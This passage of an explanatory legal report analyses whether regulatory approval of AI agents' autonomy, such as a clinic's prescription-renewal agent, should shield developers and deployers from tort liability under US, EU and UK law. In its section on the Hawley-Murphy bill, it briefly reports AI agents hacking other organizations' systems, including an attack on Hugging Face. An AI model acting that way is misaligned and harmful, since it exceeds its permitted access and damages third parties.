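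The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that negligence is too weak a rule for advanced AI because courts ask whether the developer left out a specific precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the developer wins, although the decision that mattered was to release the system at all. Weil therefore proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability. His main concern is disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so a prescription agent is far from his central case. But his criticism of negligence applies well to the missed fault, because the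 developer there can say that it ran every test a reasonable company would have run.

The DT Next editorial *Product liability* makes a similar argument with the example of a pet tiger, whose owner pays for a bite however well he trained and guarded the animal. It also cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who observes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Most American states later returned to negligence for aircraft accidents, so the precedent better supports strict liability while a technology is new and poorly understood than as a permanent rule.

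People who agree that approval should not protect a company can still disagree about when it pays. In the hidden-fault and off-list variants of the clinic's case, negligence and strict liability would probably lead to the same result, because somebody behaved badly. In the missed-fault variant, the patient could lose under negligence but win under strict liability. Hawley's public statements do not make clear which standard he prefers. His slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability, but the bill he outlined would make liability depend on reckless design or deployment. At the hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call.

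### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

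In the standard example of the excuse, Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable when its website chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. American law already leans the same way. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore cannot escape liability for its software in the way an employer sometimes can for an employee who was acting for his own purposes.

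It is unclear how much AB 316 changes in practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), described the excuse as theoretical, apparently unused in California and unlikely to succeed there, but the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it. The trade group TechNet warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability, and the committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability at all. The committee was right, because a patient in California must still prove negligence or a defect.

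The legislature also narrowed the law before passing it. In its May 2025 analysis, the committee expected AB 316 to stop defendants from arguing that an autonomous system's behavior was unforeseeable. A later analysis, California Legislature's *AB 316*, notes that Senate amendments of September 2 clarified which defenses and evidence remain available. Under the final text, a defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of anyone else.

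If the clinic were in California, AB 316 would prevent the agent's developer from defending itself by arguing that the agent made the decision, even though the increase was authorized. The developer could still argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this combination of drugs, and that the clinic should have monitored the agent better. It could also cite the state's approval, because AB 316 has no provision on approvals, but the law leaves open how much weight the approval carries.

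### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law fits this view more closely. The Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A patient could rely on it, but a company whose accounting agent paid $20,000 to a fraudulent supplier could not. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

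Member states have until the same date, December 9, 2026, to write these rules into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay. In the first months, the patient's lawyer will therefore have to read the national statute before relying on the directive.

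#### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses, the official safety requirements, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Because compliance with official requirements is only one of these circumstances, a court can find a fully compliant product defective. But if the patient shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that it was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

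The patient may also struggle to show what went wrong inside the model. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help American patients with the same problem, but it is a proposal, whereas the EU's rule is legislation.

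#### Updates and the manufacturer's control

The older rule that a defect must exist at the time of sale suits products that stay the same, such as ladders, better than AI agents that change every month. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, which includes being able to supply software updates itself or through another company. The defense that the defect arose after the sale fails if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

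The second of these rules is especially important after an authorized increase. Suppose the developer learns in March that the agent overlooks interactions with a recently approved drug, has a correction ready in April, but does not release it until July. A patient hurt in June can argue that the missing correction made the product defective, even though the state had approved that exact agent. An approval with no end date does not help the developer in that case. But a company does not become liable merely because it later releases a better version. The patient must show that the earlier version was not safe enough.

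#### The narrow defense for obeying the law

The directive has a narrow compliance defense. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect, and showing that the product met those requirements is not enough. The defense applies if a regulation forced the developer to design the agent in a particular way and that design hurt the patient. It should rarely cover an ordinary authorized increase, which permits more autonomy but does not require it. For example, a developer whose agent was allowed to renew prescriptions alone could also have obeyed the law by keeping the doctor involved.

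A developer has a better chance with the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in the developer's control. Member states can restrict this defense to some extent. The test is what anyone could have known, so the developer's ignorance is not enough. In the missed-fault case, the certifier's failure to look does not make the fault undiscoverable, because pharmacologists presumably knew about the interaction and a larger set of tests would have shown that the agent overlooked it.

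### Substantial modification

The directive also covers cases where someone other than the developer raises the limit, which American law leaves vague. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability for a defect in a part of the product that the change did not affect.

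A court first looks to product safety law to decide whether a change is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also add a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

For many AI systems, the relevant safety law is the EU's AI Act. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider (the Act's term for what is here the developer) did not foresee or plan in its first official assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the purpose for which someone assessed it. The Act has strict duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties for such a system in three situations:

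- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

After any of these, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, though it must generally cooperate and share the necessary technical information. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act does not itself give an injured person a right to compensation, so its definitions affect damages mainly through the Product Liability Directive and national negligence law.

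If the clinic were in the EU, the result would depend on how its agent's limit went up.

| How the limit went up | Who probably answers as manufacturer | What the parties would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's update lets the agent renew alone | The developer | Whether the updated agent was safe enough |
| The clinic changes a setting that the developer built and assessed | The developer | Whether the developer's assessment covered the clinic's way of using it |
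| The clinic gets around a technical lock to include drugs outside the list | The clinic, and perhaps the developer too | Whether the clinic "put into service" a system it modified only for its own use |
| The authority adds drugs to the list and nobody changes the software | The developer | Whether the developer should have foreseen use with those drugs |

An approval can therefore matter a great deal in Europe without reducing anyone's liability. If the developer plans the higher limit in advance and has it assessed, the clinic that later switches it on has not modified the system, and the developer remains liable as manufacturer. If the clinic raises the limit in a way that nobody assessed, it risks becoming the manufacturer itself. Before raising the limit, a careful deployer should want the developer's assessment to cover the increase.

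The third row is less certain than it looks because the directive was written mainly for businesses that modify and resell products, and a clinic that alters an agent for its own patients does not sell the agent. If a court decided that the clinic had not put the system into service, the patient could still sue the clinic for negligence, and the off-list prescriptions would be strong evidence.

### Dividing responsibility between the developer and the deployer

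If the approval excuses neither the developer nor the deployer, they have good reason to blame each other. Contracts complicate the dispute. Dickinson Wright reports that some AI providers' terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

The case against the developer concerns the design and the updates. The patient in the clinic's case would say that the agent should have stopped and asked a doctor when it was unsure. LaRocco and colleagues call this "calibrated" escalation, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right and it refers a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. In their survey of American prescribers, 67.4 percent said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without such a mechanism. The survey is useful evidence for a patient injured by an agent without one, although it measures what clinicians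 want rather than what developers can reliably build. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that language models are often overconfident, and an agent that is confident in a wrong answer will not refer the case.

The deployer may be liable first because it chose to use the higher limit. Permission for every clinic in the state does not make unsupervised renewals sensible in a clinic whose patients mostly see outside specialists and whose records are often out of date. The deployer is also responsible for local supervision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A clinic that ignored two warning calls from pharmacists would breach these duties, and an American court would probably find it negligent as well.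 A deployer is in the worst position if it exceeds the approved scope, because it loses whatever benefit the approval offered.

#### Driverless cars in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides these duties for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. For other AI systems, it is only an analogy. Ministers have aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the government authorizes a vehicle to drive itself in specified places and circumstances. This authorization gives the vehicle's "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, a continuing duty to make sure that the vehicle drives safely and legally.

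Some vehicles will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors generally cannot charge that person with offenses arising from how it drives, such as speeding. The person loses this protection if they do not respond after the car signals them to take control and allows enough time. They also keep duties unrelated to the driving, such as having insurance. When a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A taxi company that runs driverless cars would need this license, whoever built the software.

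Applied to the clinic, this scheme would protect the doctor when the agent made a renewal alone, but not when the doctor ignored a case the agent had referred. The developer would be responsible for the agent's medical decisions and the clinic for running the service. The Act also sets criminal penalties for companies that withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. These would apply to the hidden fault. Compensation is handled separately under an earlier law, from 2018, which makes the vehicle's insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

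#### What prescribers think is fair

The survey by LaRocco and colleagues is some of the only direct evidence on how professionals would divide responsibility for an autonomous agent. It included 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and 4 physician assistants, most of them from a single university-associated hospital system. Each respondent read four short cases in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. In two cases, the agent acted alone and did not report its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence to a clinician and asked for review, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. In each pair, the agent was confident in one case and unsure in the other.

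Respondents then rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator that cleared the agent, the health system, the clinician and the patient. They rated the three organizations above the two individuals in all four cases. The gap was smallest when the agent was unsure and had asked for review, and the clinician's rating in that case was 0.16 points higher than when the agent had been confident. Respondents always rated the patient lowest, although they knew that the patient had consented to the use of AI.

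This supports the view that clearance by a regulator should not excuse the companies, but less strongly than the headline result suggests. The average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom hardly anyone blamed, so it understates the clinician's share of the blame. The general pattern has an exception, noted in the paper's chart caption, for cases in which the agent asked for review. The average for organizations includes the regulator, so it does not isolate the developer and the health system. The respondents were also judging people in their own position, and several wrote that they would not use AI at all if they had to answer for its mistakes.

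Only 5.3 percent of the clinicians surveyed wanted the AI company to decide how unsure an agent must be before it asks for review, while 59.5 percent preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body. If a regulator set that level by law, and the agent hurt a patient because the level was too low, a European developer could argue that the defect came from obeying a legal requirement. Clinicians may therefore not be able to have regulators make the design decisions and still hold companies liable for the results.

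### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On October 1, 2026, the day after the Senate hearing, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It followed a series of break-ins by AI agents into other organizations' computer systems, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

The bill deals only with hacking. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenses.

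Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright observes is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Under the bill, liability would depend largely on whether the company took reasonable precautions rather than on what it intended, and the developer and the deployer would have separate duties. MeriTalk mentions no exemption for agents that a certifier or authority has approved. A company with a certificate would presumably offer it as evidence of reasonable safeguards, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

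The patient in the clinic's case would get nothing from this bill. An earlier bill from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would help more. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, which would settle the question that American courts have left open. But under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, a developer is liable for a design only if the developer failed to take reasonable care, so the patient would still have to prove something close to negligence in the missed-fault case.

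Congress has passed neither bill. In mid-November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the Hawley-Murphy bill among proposals for the incoming Congress, along with the CLAIM Act, a House bill on the same subject. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that supporters of AI legislation will struggle to pass it.

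### Is this unfair to a company that did everything asked of it?

The developer in the missed-fault case can reasonably complain that it seems to be paying alone for a risk that the state accepted for everyone. It disclosed its trials and passed every test. A public body weighed the benefits against the risks and approved the increase, and thousands of other patients got their medicine sooner as a result. If a jury later decides that the tests were too few, it judges the company by a standard that nobody announced in advance, and it does so knowing that the harm occurred.

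One reason to hold the company liable despite the approval is that it asked for the permission and did not have to use it. Similarly, a driver whom the state has tested and licensed is still liable for carelessly hitting someone. The license makes it lawful to drive but does not guarantee that the driver will always make good decisions. Utah took much the same position when it described its permission to Doctronic as regulatory relief and not an endorsement.

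Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring a problem that the certifier had not thought to ask about. If the developer tested well beyond the official list, watched the results and corrected faults quickly, it has a good chance of owing nothing. The injured patient then bears the $1 million loss, which seems no fairer than making the developer pay, since the patient had no say in the tests and no share in the profits.

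Strict liability needs a different justification, because it makes even a careful company pay. Its supporters say that the payment is a cost of the activity, like wages or electricity, and not a punishment. A developer whose agent handles 5 million renewals a year could cover one $1 million injury by adding 20 cents to the price of each renewal. The argument is weaker for the clinic, which saves $200,000 a year and would lose five years of savings to one such injury. The clinic also cannot inspect or correct the model. Holding the developer strictly liable and the deployer liable only for negligence is therefore sensible. European law does roughly this, as long as the deployer has not modified the system.

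The complaint is strongest when the authority dictated the design. Suppose the state, worried about delays, approved the agent on condition that it send every listed renewal to the pharmacy within a minute, without waiting for a doctor to review it. A patient who then argues that a doctor should have checked the renewal is criticizing the state's decision, because the developer could not have added that check without breaking the law. The EU's defense exists for this situation, and people who otherwise treat approval as only a minimum standard should accept it.

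## The view that official approval should protect: compliance defenses and preemption

A developer has a good excuse when the state dictated the design that hurt someone. Supporters of legal protection would extend that excuse to many companies whose products an authority only reviewed and allowed. They argue that a jury should not award damages for a risk that a competent public body has studied and accepted. American law already works this way for the most dangerous medical devices and, since June 2026, for health warnings on pesticide labels. It does not work this way for most other approved products. Whether approval protects a company depends largely on what the agency had decided.

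### Why a jury should not decide the question again

An authority deciding whether to approve a change can count the people it would protect, who never come to court. Suppose that when doctors sign every renewal, 12 patients per 100,000 renewals suffer serious harm because their medicine runs out while they wait. When the agent renews alone, nobody waits, but it misses dangerous interactions that seriously injure five patients. Approving the change would therefore prevent seven serious injuries per 100,000 renewals. A jury would meet one of the five injured patients but none of the 12 whom the change protected, because nobody knows who they are. If each of the five won $1 million, the developer would pay $5 million for a change that made patients safer overall. Justice Antonin Scalia gave a similar reason for protection in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a Supreme Court case on medical devices.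 He wrote that a jury sees the harm a design caused but not the patients who benefited from it.

This argument is strong against a claim that a doctor should have signed, because the state made exactly that trade-off. It is much weaker against a claim that the developer should have built a better interaction check, which might have protected the 12 and the five. The state compared two ways of working and may never have asked whether the developer could cheaply improve one of them.

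Juries in different states can also reach opposite conclusions about the same product. One might find that the agent should have referred more cases to doctors, and another that it referred too many and delayed treatment. The pesticide industry has made this complaint for years. According to Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*, the trade group CropLife America argued in 2022 that lay juries could force companies to print false cancer warnings, and that "crying wolf" harms public health.

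It also seems unfair to punish a company for obeying the law. The U.S. Supreme Court majority made this point in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about the weed killer Roundup. Federal rules barred Monsanto from adding a cancer warning without permission, and the majority objected to penalizing the company for a label the government had required. Approval to raise an AI system's autonomy limit rarely puts a developer in that position, because it permits the increase without requiring it.

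### When compliance is only evidence

Compliance with a safety statute or regulation is evidence that a product's design or warnings are not defective, but a compliant product may still be defective. The standard statement of this rule is section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks it was meant to reduce.

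Under an exception in the Restatement's commentary, a court may occasionally treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the lawsuit, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. In the clinic's missed-fault case, the developer would meet the first condition because the approval is only months old. It would struggle to meet the second because the certifier's tests contained no case like this patient's. Supporters of protection could reasonably ask only that courts apply this exception more often.

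### Michigan and Texas

Some legislatures have gone further, and Michigan went furthest. Under a 1995 statute, a drug company was not liable if the FDA had approved the drug, and the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the company's control. A company lost this protection if it bribed FDA officials or deliberately withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the agency's decision. In 2011, a Michigan appeals court used the statute to bar even the state's own suit over money its Medicaid program had spent on the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck had withdrawn in 2004.

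Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal in December 2023 that took effect in early 2024. Michigan kept a milder rule for products in general. A company gets a rebuttable presumption that it is not liable if the aspect of the product that allegedly caused the harm met the relevant government standards or had an agency's approval.

Since 2003, Texas courts have presumed that a drug company is not liable for inadequate warnings if it used the ones the FDA approved. A patient can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the company withheld important information from the FDA or promoted the drug for an unapproved use that caused the injury. A separate Texas provision creates a similar presumption for other products that comply with a mandatory federal standard on the risk in question, or that a federal agency approved after fully considering their risks and benefits. A plaintiff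 can overcome that presumption by proving that the standard or the approval process was inadequate to protect the public.

If the Michigan and Texas rules covered AI agents, the patient in the missed-fault case would get nothing under Michigan's old statute. The Texas presumption would not apply, because it depends on federal standards and approvals, and the approval in the clinic example came from the state. If the approval were federal, the patient could use the gap in the tests to argue that the approval process was inadequate.

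### Preemption and what the agency had decided

Preemption is clearest when a federal statute expressly displaces state law or when nobody could obey both. The Supreme Court also sometimes finds preemption where state law would obstruct the purposes of Congress, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains. In most of the leading cases, the result depended on how closely the agency had examined the disputed feature and whether it had left the company free to change that feature.

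#### Medical devices

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the device through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, the full review for high-risk devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her design claim proceed because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older one and had not decided that its design was safe.

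In *Riegel*, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had premarket approval, and its manufacturer could not change the design or label in ways that affected safety without further FDA approval. The Court held that the federal Medical Device Amendments of 1976 preempted the Riegels' claims because the claims would have added to the FDA's requirements. A patient can still sue over a "parallel" duty, meaning a state-law duty that matches a federal one. For example, a patient could recover damages under state law if a company sold a catheter that departed from the approved design.

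Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* is the more relevant precedent for their developers. Bloomberg Law notes that companies with premarket approval rely on the Supreme Court's reading of the 1976 statute to defeat product claims. Tschider, a law professor, argues that the FDA has not effectively addressed the safety of AI devices, and that injured patients should be able to recover damages where its review falls short. *Riegel* limits such recovery for devices with premarket approval.

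#### Seat belts and airbags

In both leading vehicle cases, a federal standard let manufacturers choose between safety features, and an injured person argued that the manufacturer had chosen the worse one.

Alexis Geier was hurt in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. The Department of Transportation had phased in airbags alongside other devices such as automatic seat belts, partly because it feared a public backlash and wanted manufacturers to try different solutions. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that a state duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan. The Court reached this result even though the vehicle safety statute says that compliance does not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

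In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger had died wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a minivan. The federal standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. The Department of Transportation had permitted lap belts mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts there were worth the cost, not because it wanted a mix of both on the road, so the Court let the family's claim proceed. An agency's permission therefore blocks a claim only if keeping the choice open was important to the agency's goals.

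#### Drug warnings

Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her award because an FDA rule let the company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and the agency had not rejected a stronger warning. To win on preemption, the company needed clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning.

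*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) made that test more precise. Hundreds of patients claimed that Merck should have warned that its osteoporosis drug Fosamax could cause fractures of the thigh bone. The FDA had rejected a warning Merck proposed, but the patients said the agency did so only because Merck had described the fractures badly. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning. The Court also held that a judge, rather than a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

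Generic drugs are an exception to this pattern. Their manufacturers must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it on their own. For that reason, the Court in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) found the claims preempted even though the FDA had not considered and rejected the stronger warning. As a result, a patient's right to sue could depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic.

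#### Roundup

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7 to 2 to reverse the Missouri decision upholding that award. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

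The majority relied on the fact that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evaluated glyphosate, the main ingredient, several times since the 1970s, concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer, and approved labels without a cancer warning. Monsanto then had to use the approved label. The majority contrasted this with *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers said a pesticide had damaged their crops. The EPA had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked, so its approval could not block claims on that question.

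Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that Missouri's duty to give adequate warnings matched the federal statute's own ban on selling pesticides without necessary warnings. In her view, approval is only initial evidence that a label is adequate. Her best example was from 1999, when the EPA approved a label for Monsanto's Roundup that did not warn that the product could leak onto the user. The agency soon decided that the label was inadequate and fined Monsanto for it. The majority had the government's assurance that the EPA does not penalize companies for failing to change an approved label, but the fine is hard to reconcile with that assurance.

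Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. The law firm Dechert expects it to affect other products governed by similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* says that it applies "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk", which leaves open whether it applies where the agency has not. The law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) likewise ties the decision to warnings the EPA had found unnecessary after assessing the data.

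The federal government's position changed during the litigation. In 2022 it told the Court that federal law did not rule out state warnings about chronic risks such as cancer, according to Capital Press. Four years later, under another president, it supported Monsanto, as KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man* (2026) reports. The EPA's scientific conclusion about glyphosate stayed the same, but the government's change of position is a reason to doubt that an agency's view of its own authority is purely expert judgment.

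### Applying the cases to a raised autonomy limit

The cases suggest that protection is strongest where the agency examined the feature that caused the harm and barred the company from changing it on its own. This pattern is not a rule, because the wording of each statute matters. The generic-drug decision also shows that such a restriction can be enough to protect the company even if nobody examined the feature closely.

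Congress has not passed a general preemption clause for AI like those for medical devices and pesticides. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists how advance regulation of AI should interact with later liability among the questions still to settle. To test the principle, suppose that the FDA, rather than a state, regulates the prescription agent as a medical device, and that the injured patient argues that a doctor should have signed the renewal.

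| What the FDA had done | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the agent with a similar one already on sale | *Lohr* | The claim proceeds |
| Permitted unsupervised renewal without any particular wish to see it used | *Williamson* | The claim proceeds |
| Permitted it as part of a deliberate plan to reduce delays | *Geier* | Federal law may block the claim, if the agency's records show that plan |
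| Approved the agent but let the developer restore the signature at any time | *Wyeth* | The claim proceeds, unless the FDA had refused such a change |
| Gave premarket approval to unsupervised renewal and barred changes without permission | *Riegel* | Federal law probably blocks the claim |

The second and fourth rows most naturally describe an authorized increase. An autonomy limit is normally a maximum, so a developer that keeps its agent below it can comply with both the approval and a jury verdict that calls for more caution. Monsanto, by contrast, could not print a more cautious label than the approved one. A developer that wants protection would therefore prefer an approval that prescribes exactly when the agent must act alone and when it must ask. But the developer could then no longer tighten the agent's behavior overnight after a bad report.

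*Riegel* can also protect a company for features that the agency barely examined. Premarket approval covers the whole device, so a court applying *Riegel* would be unlikely to ask whether the FDA had tested this particular pair of drugs. In the missed-fault case, the patient could lose the claims about both the signature and the interaction check, even though the argument that an expert body had weighed the risk is weakest in that case.

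None of this would give the clinic much protection. A claim that the clinic switched on unsupervised renewals for unsuitable patients, or ignored pharmacists' warnings, concerns how it cared for patients, not how the developer should have designed the device. If federal law protected the developer, the patient's lawyer would pursue the clinic, which could have to pay the whole $1 million for a fault in software it could not inspect.

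### Software changes that the FDA approves in advance

AI developers update their products far more often than catheter manufacturers do. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a developer's planned changes together with the device, and the developer can then make them without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current recommendations for AI devices that reach the market through 510(k) clearance, premarket approval or De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of low-to-moderate-risk devices.

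FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, describes the three parts of a plan in detail. The developer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests and how updates reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. For the prescription agent, a plan might allow the developer to add 40 drugs to the interaction checker, as long as each new version catches at least 99 percent of known dangerous combinations in 2,000 test cases.

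Some changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), and removing the doctor could easily be one of them. The FDA generally expects planned changes to keep a device within its original intended use, and an agent that issues prescriptions arguably has a different use from one that drafts them. Most manufacturers of AI devices also did not use change control plans, according to a research letter covering 2023 to 2025 (RAPS, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

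No court appears to have ruled yet on whether preemption covers a change made under such a plan. The developer would argue that the FDA examined the change in advance, and that federal law required the developer to follow the plan. The patient would answer that the FDA approved a procedure and never saw the version that caused the injury.

The route to market would probably matter most. For a device with premarket approval, the developer's argument is good if the plan specified the change and the pass mark closely, and weaker if the plan left the developer a wide choice. For a device with 510(k) clearance, *Lohr* suggests the developer has little or no protection, although it could argue that a detailed plan imposes specific federal requirements, which an ordinary clearance does not. De Novo classification falls between the two because the FDA reviews the safety of a new type of device directly,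 but less exhaustively than in premarket approval.

A plan could also help the patient. If the developer ran only 1,500 of the 2,000 test cases it promised, it may have violated a federal requirement. Even under *Riegel*, the patient could then bring a parallel claim for damages if the missing tests would have exposed the fault.

### Approvals that go out of date

Durnell objected that an approval can protect a label long after new evidence has undermined it. The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that the pesticide statute already provides ways to keep approvals current. Manufacturers must report new information about harmful effects, and face civil and criminal penalties if they do not. The EPA can demand more data, require a new label or cancel the registration, and it must review every pesticide at least once every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to act and can challenge its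 refusal in court.

Those safeguards did not work smoothly even for glyphosate. In 2022 a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on the chemical, but Durnell's claim still failed because the EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning. Jackson argued that lawsuits help keep labels up to date by giving manufacturers a reason to look for injuries. A later section examines whether companies become less careful without that pressure.

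A 15-year review would be useless for an agent that changes every month. Supporters of protection can meet the objection by limiting protection to the version the authority examined and the evidence it had at the time. If the developer learned of two missed interactions after approval and did nothing, the patient's claim about the months that followed would go ahead as usual. This protection is narrower than what the Court gave Monsanto, but it fits the reason for protecting approved products, since no expert body has weighed a risk that was undiscovered at approval.

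### Approvals that set only a minimum

Only some official standards are minimums. The department's rule allowing lap belts in *Williamson* was one, but the airbag plan in *Geier* was a compromise that a stricter rule would have upset. Supporters of protection are right that a court should determine which kind of standard it is dealing with before it lets a jury require more than the standard does.

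Approvals of AI agents so far seem mostly to set minimum standards. Utah requires Nolla Health's acne system to reach 95 percent agreement with doctors, but the company could exceed that, so a jury that expected 97 percent would not contradict the state. The argument for protection from liability would be stronger if an authority had considered 97 percent and rejected it, for instance because the system would then refer so many patients that treatment came too late.

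If meeting a minimum standard fully protected companies from liability, they would be tempted to do no more than that. According to NTIA, The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, warned the federal government about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. The warning is more about private audits than public approvals, but it applies to both if the company can choose who examines it or how hard the test is.

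### Approvals based on concealed data

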